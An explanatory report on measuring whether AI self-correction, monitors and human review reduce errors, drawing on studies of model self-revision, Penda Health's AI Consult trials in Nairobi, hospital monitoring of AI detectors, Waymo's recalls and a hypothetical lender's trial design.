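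Medical dictation shows what can go wrong when a model corrects text without access to the source. In *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts*, Kudryavtsev, Borodin and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to correct its own transcripts. Without the recording, it introduced errors into 12.8% of the correct transcripts, including one in which "loss of hair" became "loss of hearing". With the recording, it did so in 2.3%.

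The model changed a misspelling of oxiconazole, an antifungal, to OxyContin, an opioid painkiller, in a transcript from a separate speech recogniser. When given the recording, it found the right drug.

The damage rates are rough because they include mere spelling changes and the two versions had different instructions. Still, the self-corrected transcripts had almost the same overall word error rate with and without the recording, so a hospital that compared only error rates would have had no reason to prefer the safer version.

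Outside information can also make answers worse if it comes from an unreliable source. Reitich gave Llama 3.2 another model's worked solutions to 500 arithmetic problems. Llama 3.2 had solved 83.8% of the problems alone, but solved only 67.4% after seeing the solutions from that model, Mistral, because it corrected 32 wrong answers and changed 114 right ones to wrong. When Mistral received Llama 3.2's solutions instead, its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%. In a programming test, Llama 3.2 revised 357 programs that already worked. It broke 28 of them when it worked alone and 100 when it also received material from Mistral. Because a second model's opinion does not test whether an answer is correct, a contract that requires an "external check" should specify what information the check uses.

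A reliable check protects right answers because the system revises only those that fail it. The repair and damage rates can then be broken down into

r = share of wrong answers that fail the check × share of those that revision repairs

b = share of right answers that fail the check × share of those that revision damages

Suppose a check at the lender catches 60% of wrong decisions and the system corrects 80% of those, for a repair rate of 48%. Suppose the check also wrongly flags 0.5% of right decisions and the system makes half of those wrong, for a damage rate of 0.25%. The lender would repair 960 decisions a year and damage 245, raising its accuracy from 98% to 98.7%. Most of the benefit comes from the check's low false-alarm rate, so that is the first figure to ask a supplier about.

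### Models trained to correct themselves

Developers can train a model to check its work instead of only prompting it to, most simply by showing it examples of mistakes and their corrections. According to *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), Kumar and colleagues found in 2024 that this training can fail in two ways. Some models learned to correct the mistakes in the examples but not their own. Others learned to write a strong first answer and then hardly revised it, which may be acceptable to a deployer.

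Reinforcement learning instead lets the model attempt problems and rewards good results. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) credits this approach, more than imitation of examples, with making self-correction usable. A newer method in *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) trains the model on individual steps. After a wrong step, it favours a continuation that corrects the mistake over one that carries on from it.

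Training a model to correct itself can't make up for missing reasoning ability. *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* tested reinforcement learning on models that reasoned poorly in Korean. The training did not teach them to correct their mistakes in Korean, and it did not effectively improve their reasoning. A benefit office that serves people in several languages should therefore measure, for each language, how often self-correction fixes wrong answers and how often it makes right answers wrong.

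Many current models already check and revise their reasoning before they answer. In the break-even rule, these corrections count towards p, the accuracy of the first answer. Tie and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3, which is trained to do this, gained little from additional correction methods, although the extra steps took time. A provider that advertises a self-correcting model may therefore mean that its first answers are better. The buyer still has to test whether a further pass improves them, and the break-even rule is harder to satisfy when the first answers are more accurate.

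### Revising only the doubtful cases

The lender could limit revision to the decisions its monitor flags. At the 97% threshold, 1,600 of the 11,400 flagged decisions are wrong, so accuracy among them is only 86%. This is just below the 88% break-even level for Gemini 3 Pro's rates. If those rates and the ones from Tie and colleagues applied to the flagged cases, the options would compare like this:

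| Who reconsiders the 11,400 flagged decisions | Repaired | Damaged | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model alone, at Gemini 3 Pro's rates | 400 | 340 | 60 |
| The model with a search for evidence, at Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rates | 750 | 440 | 310 |
| Officers who recognise two-thirds of errors and overturn no right decisions | 1,070 | 0 | 1,070 |

The true gain from revision by the model alone could well be negative, because a model is probably more likely to change a right answer when its initial confidence was low. The officers' row also overstates the gain, since people overturn some right decisions too. But the gap between the two is large, and the lender would be unwise to replace its officers with a second pass by the same model.

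Zhang tested selective revision with a program that predicted from the first answer whether a second pass would help. On reading questions, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 80.8% to 72.3% when it revised every answer, but rose to 86.0% when the program chose which answers to revise. With a different model on questions about cause and effect, always revising raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, while the program prevented any improvement. Zhang calls these results exploratory because not all of them could be matched to saved test runs. A deployer should compare selective revision with both never revising and always revising.

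### A decision procedure

The deployer can settle what the system may do by asking these questions in order:

1. Has the decision taken effect, or would the revision leave the affected person worse off? If so, a person decides.
2. Can a program check the disputed step completely, as with a sum or a date? If so, the system may revise automatically, but only after the original fails the check and only if the new version passes.
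3. Can a database or document supply the missing fact? If so, the system may propose a revision. It may apply the revision itself only if the source is reliable, the match is unambiguous, and tests on the deployer's own cases satisfy the break-even rule.
4. Is there no outside information? Then the first answer stands unless the monitor flags it, in which case it goes to a person.

The stranger's missed payment falls under the third question. The birth years differ, but that doesn't show which record is wrong, because the applicant may have mistyped hers. The system should hold the refusal and query Nordtel. If Nordtel confirms that the account belongs to someone born in 1961 at a different address, the system can remove the entry and recalculate the score as 2.6. If Nordtel doesn't answer, a loan officer takes the case.

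The first question matters most for AI agents, which take actions while still working through a task. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors by agents using websites and office software. The agents recovered from 725 of them without help, often within a few steps. One typed a departure city into the browser's address bar, noticed the mistake and reopened the airline's page. Letting an agent continue is reasonable when a mistake is this easy to undo. But an agent about to send a refusal or stop a benefit payment should have to pass an outside check first, because recovering a few steps later may be too late.

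For automatic revision, the provider has to report both the recovery rate and the damage rate. *VentAgent* (2026) reports a recovery rate above 92% for a system that plans ventilator settings, but a hospital can't tell from that figure how often revision spoils good settings. If a system is 98% accurate and repairs a quarter of its errors, revision lowers its accuracy once the damage rate exceeds about 0.5%. To show that the damage rate is below that limit, the provider would need, by the zero-failure rule, at least 600 right decisions that went through revision without any becoming wrong.

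Those decisions should resemble the deployer's own. In Reitich's experiments, accuracy predictions based on rates from a mixed set of problems were off by an average of 7 percentage points when applied to problems of a single difficulty level. Using separate rates for each level roughly halved the error. A lender should likewise measure the rates separately for simple and complicated applications.

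### Why the log needs both versions

If the system overwrites its first answer, nobody can calculate its repair and damage rates later, and the deployer has the same uncertainty as in the GPT-4 experiment. Reitich recommends recording the outcome before and after every self-correction step. Besides the usual fields, the log should contain both answers, what triggered the revision, any outside evidence and which version took effect. Keeping the first answer also lets an officer restore it if the revision turns out to be wrong.

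The log shows which decisions changed but not which version was right, so the lender needs officers to re-examine the changed decisions, ideally without knowing which version came first. When the only options are approval and refusal, every change either corrects an error or creates one, so officers can measure the net effect of revision from the changed decisions alone. If the system changes 500 decisions a year, reviewing them at 15 minutes each takes 125 hours. If the original decision was right in more than half of them, the lender should switch automatic revision off.

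## Measuring whether checks reduce errors in live use

When a system revises its own answer, the log shows what it would otherwise have decided, but there is no such record when a check advises a person. If a clinician prescribes the right drug after a warning, nobody knows what she would have prescribed without it. To find out whether the warnings help, evaluators have to compare clinicians who get them with similar clinicians who don't.

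Here are four things an organisation can measure about a check, from the weakest evidence to the strongest:

| Measurement | At the invented lender | Question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts raised | The monitor flags 11,400 decisions a year | Are the alerts right? |
| Errors confirmed | 1,600 of the flagged decisions are wrong | Does anyone act on the alerts, and would someone have corrected these errors anyway? |
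| Errors avoided | Fewer wrong decisions than in a comparison group without the check | Did the avoided errors matter? |
| Harm avoided | Fewer people who lose a home or take on a debt they can't repay | Will it still work after an update, or somewhere else? |

### AI Consult in Nairobi

Two studies from Kenya measured both errors and harm. Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi where clinical officers, practitioners with a three-year diploma, see most patients. Its AI Consult tool uses the language model GPT-4o to read an officer's notes and warn of possible mistakes. Because the tool checks the clinicians' work, the studies can't show whether an AI system catches its own errors.

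Whenever an officer finishes a field such as diagnosis or medication, the software sends the notes to the model in the background. A green tick means no concern. A yellow bell offers advice that the officer can open or ignore. A red alert pops up, and she must acknowledge it before continuing, but she can keep her decision.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the officers in each clinic. For the others, it ran in "shadow mode", which logged the alerts without showing them to anyone. Independent physicians then rated a random sample of the notes without knowing which group they came from. GPT-4.1 also rated notes.

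| Type of error | Reduction, rated by physicians | Errors avoided per 100 visits | Reduction, rated by GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 8.8 | 47% |
| Choice of tests | 10% | 3.6 | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 5.5 | 19% |
| Treatment | 13% | 7.2 | 22% |

The physicians were strict; the published figures imply they found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. They often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error (agreement beyond chance was between 0.22 and 0.29, where 1 is perfect). Because they didn't know which visits used the tool, their disagreement probably obscured the difference rather than creating it. GPT-4.1's larger figures deserve more suspicion because, as the researchers acknowledge, officers had been adjusting their notes to satisfy one language model, and another may rate those notes more favorably. OpenAI, which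 makes both models, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

The study measured the effect of the tool combined with coaching, so a clinic that buys the tool without the coaching should expect a smaller benefit. In the first month, officers with the tool left red alerts unresolved almost as often as officers in the other group left shadow alerts unresolved, in 35% to 40% of visits. Treatment errors were only 4% lower with the tool, a difference that could have been chance. Penda then made the tool faster, coached officers, and showed them how their use of it compared with their colleagues'. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at 40% in the other group.

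Shadow mode also let the researchers compare the colour of the last alert with the physicians' ratings. Of the visits that ended on red, 68% contained a treatment error, compared with 34% of those that ended on green. Errors in the choice of tests were about as common after red (29%) as after green (31%), so the colour did not help identify them. Because about a third of green visits contained an error of each type, an officer who took the green tick as approval would often have been wrong.

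### A randomised trial with patient outcomes

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the tool helps patients. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned hospital transfer, a missed diagnosis and death. Research assistants who didn't know which group each patient was in phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and two family physicians independently judged each reported event.

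Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The interval extends from 45% lower odds to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit. The trial was also too small to rule out rare harms.

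The crude and adjusted figures point in opposite directions because the two groups attended different clinics. The Zimmerman clinic contributed 23% of the patients with the tool but only 9% of those without it, while the Pipeline clinic contributed 2% and 13%. An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a comparison:

| Treatment failures | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
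| Clinic with sicker patients | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 98 of 4,000 (2.45%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) |

The tool does better in each clinic but worse in the total, because most of its patients were sicker to begin with. Adjustment compares patients within clinics. In the real trial, the estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics. However, the statistical model pulls the clinics' estimates towards one another, so the 14 results are not independent evidence.

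The adjusted figure is better because it was the trial's main analysis and the imbalance between clinics is large, but neither figure is distinguishable from no effect. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. A reader could easily miss that there were more failures with the tool, and that the decrease appears only after adjustment.

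### What reviewers thought of 1,000 serious alerts

A panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red alerts and rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases, neutral in 40, and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 42. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, followed it partly in 573, and ignored it in 232. The panel considered the officer's choice justified in 284 cases.

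If the panel was right, the tool's main weakness was that people didn't act on its good advice, which a better model would not fix. The review can't show how many mistakes the tool missed, because it covered only visits with a red alert.

### Why better notes need not mean healthier patients

The panel also rated the notes from 2,000 visits. With the tool, the odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. Part of this difference may come from better writing, because officers could copy the tool's suggestions into their notes. Agweyu and colleagues found no clear improvement in the specific practices they examined, such as the use of antibiotics for fever, the use of malaria drugs and the treatment of high blood pressure.

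Fewer treatment errors may not produce a detectable difference in outcomes. If the tool prevented treatment errors in 7 of every 100 visits, as in the 2025 study, and each error would have raised the risk of treatment failure by 2 percentage points, it would prevent about seven failures among the 4,693 patients with the tool, too few to distinguish from chance. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

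Some outcome measures can look better when clinicians make mistakes. In the 2025 study, 12.3% of patients who received only appropriate medicines later sought care elsewhere, compared with 7.9% of those who received inappropriate ones. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients judge a visit partly by whether they get the medicine they expected. A clinic that measured success by how few patients sought further care would therefore favour unnecessary prescriptions.

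For most deployers, errors avoided is the right main measure, provided that independent people judge the errors. Deployers should still record harm, but those with only a few thousand cases can't expect the data to show clearly whether checks reduce it.

### Monitoring AI systems in hospitals

Hospitals that use AI to detect bleeding in the brain can check its results against the report a radiologist already writes on the same scan. Flanders, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance*, had nine language models read the conclusions of 29,766 reports from 14 hospitals and record whether the radiologist had found a bleed. If the report and the detector disagree, one of them may be wrong. The comparison adds no work for radiologists, who often resist requests to verify AI results.

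The radiologists' reports are an imperfect standard for judging the detector. Of 1,726 that the researchers read themselves, 14% were too vague or incomplete to show whether there was bleeding inside the skull. The language models that read the reports also sometimes counted swelling on the scalp as bleeding inside the skull. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the detector scored 0.52 against the reports when GPT-4o alone read them and 0.57 when all nine models voted. A hospital that switched from the first method to the second might wrongly think that its detector had improved. The radiologists had also seen the detector's result before they wrote their reports, so an error that misled them would count as agreement.

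Rohren, Ahmadzade and colleagues (2025), in *Post-deployment Monitoring of AI Performance in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection by ChatGPT*, applied a similar method to 332,809 scans from 37 practices. In a sample of 200 cases that radiologists reviewed, the odds of a false alarm were about seven times as high on Philips scanners. A practice with Philips scanners could follow this up by retesting the detector on its own images. Both studies measured only detection, and neither tested whether hospitals that monitor their detectors make fewer wrong diagnoses.

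Stanford Medicine comes closer to a before-and-after comparison with ChatEHR, a system that lets staff ask a language model questions about a patient's record. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes how the hospital monitors it. Only about 5% of users rate its answers, so the hospital would learn little from ratings alone. The team therefore uses an automated method to check each claim in a sample of summaries against the patient's record.

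| Unsupported claims per summary | Pilot, July 2025 (447 summaries) | After launch, September to December 2025 (719 summaries) |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicted by the record | 1.75 | 1.60 |
| Not found in the record | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Total | 2.49 | 2.33 |

The total fell by 6%, but this doesn't show that monitoring improved the summaries. There was no comparison group, and the system went from about 150 pilot users to more than 1,000, who may have asked different questions about different patients. The figures also don't show how many of these claims a clinician noticed, or whether any affected a patient's care.

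For fixed tasks, such as finding patients who may need hospice care, Shah and colleagues keep a set of cases with answers that clinicians have agreed on, and retest the system on them whenever the underlying model changes. Any deployer can use this method to catch updates that make the system worse on known cases, though it won't catch new kinds of error.

### Waymo's repairs

Waymo's driverless taxis act without anyone approving each decision. The company's recall filings give dates for several repairs. After staff or outsiders notice a fault, Waymo's engineers correct it by changing the software or restricting where the cars may drive.

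One fault led Waymo cars to pass school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, filed with the US car safety regulator NHTSA, Waymo installed a fix in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025. It knew of 12 traffic citations by then. The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 violations, Government Technology reported. Five of them came after Waymo assured the district in a letter on 5 November that updates were in place, though some of those cars may not yet have had the new software.

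A year later, the regulator opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the software fix had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the fix, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

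The later incidents prove that the fix didn't eliminate the fault, but it may still have helped. Suppose there had been 12 incidents in the 7 weeks before a fix and 20 in the 50 weeks after it. Most would have come after the fix, yet the weekly rate would have fallen by more than three-quarters. To judge a repair, the regulator needs the number of incidents per encounter with a stopped bus, both before and after the repair. Citations are a poor substitute because they cover only violations that somebody reported or recorded.

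Waymo's response to closed freeway lanes shows the difference between avoiding a fault and repairing it. The Washington Times (2026) counted 13 times in April and May 2026 when Waymo's cars drove into freeway construction zones. Waymo told Quartz (2026) that it had restricted its freeway driving in May. It began installing new software on 16 June, according to the recall notice *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026).

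In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's robotaxis from the state's freeways. It said three of them had driven into construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported that Waymo then stopped driving on freeways nationwide and filed a new recall without a finished remedy. Hale's *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (2026) reported that the recall followed 11 entries into closed lanes.

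Keeping the cars off freeways works immediately, because a car that never uses a freeway can't enter a closed freeway lane. Only tests and later driving can show whether a software repair works. A contract for any automated system should therefore let the buyer restrict the system as soon as a serious fault appears, and lift the restriction only after the repair passes a test on cases like those that went wrong.

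Waymo says its technology outperforms comparable human drivers and greatly reduces injury crashes, Claims Journal reported. This claim compares human drivers with the entire service, including its sensors, driving style and choice of routes. It doesn't compare Waymo with and without its monitoring and repairs. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents, so a count of injury crashes would not include them.

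Waymo could measure the effect of a repair by installing it in a random half of its fleet first and comparing incidents per mile between the two halves. It released the school-bus fix gradually, but over only 12 days, which is too short to compare such rare events. Waymo also shouldn't delay fixing a dangerous fault in half its cars just to get better data.

### Loosening review in stages

A deployer can also start with full human review and loosen it as evidence accumulates. Suppose a clinic runs a pilot in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit, choosing only from a short list of creams. Physicians review its work in three stages. The limits in the last column come from the zero-failure rule and assume that the physicians find no errors.

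| Patients | Review by a physician | Highest error rate still plausible at the end of the stage |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves each prescription before it takes effect | About 3% |
| Up to the 500th | Checks each decision afterwards | About 0.6% |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample | Depends on the size of the sample |

A limit of 3% is weak evidence for ending advance approval. It may be enough for a mild condition and a short list of creams, but it would not be enough for insulin. Even a sample of 500 patients provides little information about rare harms. If one patient in 1,000 has a serious reaction that the system should have predicted, there is a 61% chance that the first 500 include no such patient.

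The limits also assume that the physicians recognise every error. A physician who sees the system's prescription first may approve a wrong one, as the experiments on overreliance suggest. Physicians in the pilot could test this by writing their own prescriptions for some patients before seeing the system's. Any prescription that a physician corrects during the first stage has to count as an error by the system, even though the patient never received it. One such error among the first 100 patients would raise the limit from 3% to 4.7%. Each step in a scheme like this should therefore depend on the errors found as well as the number of patients.

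A clean record would show that the system rarely makes mistakes, but it wouldn't show that the reviews prevent any. To measure what the reviews contribute, the people running the pilot would have to count the prescriptions that physicians changed and have someone other than those physicians judge whether the original or the changed version was better.

### A trial for the lender

The hypothetical lender has one loan officer, who reviews the 5,000 files a year on which the monitor's confidence is below 90% and has time for about 1,000 more. The monitor's confidence is between 90% and 97% on another 6,400 files, and about 450 of these decisions (7%) are wrong. The lender wants to know whether to hire a second officer to review these files.

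The log shows which decisions an officer changes, but it can't show on its own whether her reviews reduce errors, because some wrongly refused applicants would have objected and got the loan anyway. The lender also needs a comparison group of files she doesn't review. Since she doesn't have time for all 6,400 files, the lender can create this group fairly by using a lottery to choose which ones she reviews.

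1. The lender draws 1,000 files for review and 1,000 for comparison as they come in. It draws separately for approvals and refusals, and for newcomers and other applicants, so that both groups have the same mix.
2. In the comparison group, the system's decision takes effect and the monitor's alert stays hidden, as in Penda's shadow mode.
3. Some alerts never enter the lottery. If the monitor finds a definite conflict, such as two different birth years, the file always goes to the officer. In the 2025 study, a young adult in the comparison group died after the silent tool had raised several red alerts that might have led to closer examination.
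4. After 60 days, independent assessors decide what the right result would have been. They see the original documents but not the officer's notes, the group or the decision. A second assessor reads a quarter of the files to measure how often they agree.
5. The lender counts the wrong decisions that are still in force in each group, and then corrects them.

The main result is the difference between the two groups in the share of wrong decisions still in force. Good decisions that the officer overturned count as wrong, so she can't improve the result simply by changing more decisions. The lender should also compare how long applicants waited and how many withdrew.

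With 1,000 files per group, the trial has more than an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 7% to 4%. If the lender randomised all applications, it would need tens of thousands per group, because the second officer would not handle most of them.

The assessors need to be accurate. If they recognise only 80% of the wrong decisions and mistake 5% of the right ones for errors, the same fall would appear as a drop from 10.3% to 8%, and the trial would need about 2,600 files per group. The lender should therefore test the assessment on 50 old files first and clarify the instructions wherever the assessors disagree.

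The assessments cost about €25,000, at the usual €10 per file. With only one officer, the trial takes a year. A temporary second officer would shorten it to about four months, the time it takes for 2,000 such files to arrive, plus the 60 days of waiting.

The lender should decide in advance what result would justify hiring. At €10 per review and €300 per wrong decision, the officer has to prevent at least one error per 30 reviews to cover the cost, which means lowering the error rate by at least 3.3 percentage points. Suppose the trial finds that 7% of decisions are wrong without review and 2.3% with it, a difference of 4.7 points with a margin of error of about 1.8 points. The lender could then be confident that review prevents errors, and fairly confident that a second officer would save more than she costs.

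The trial would prevent only about 47 wrong decisions, far too few to show a difference in how many people lose a home. The lender can still ask the wrongly refused applicants in the comparison group what happened to them during those 60 days. Their answers would help the lender judge whether €300 is a realistic price for an error.
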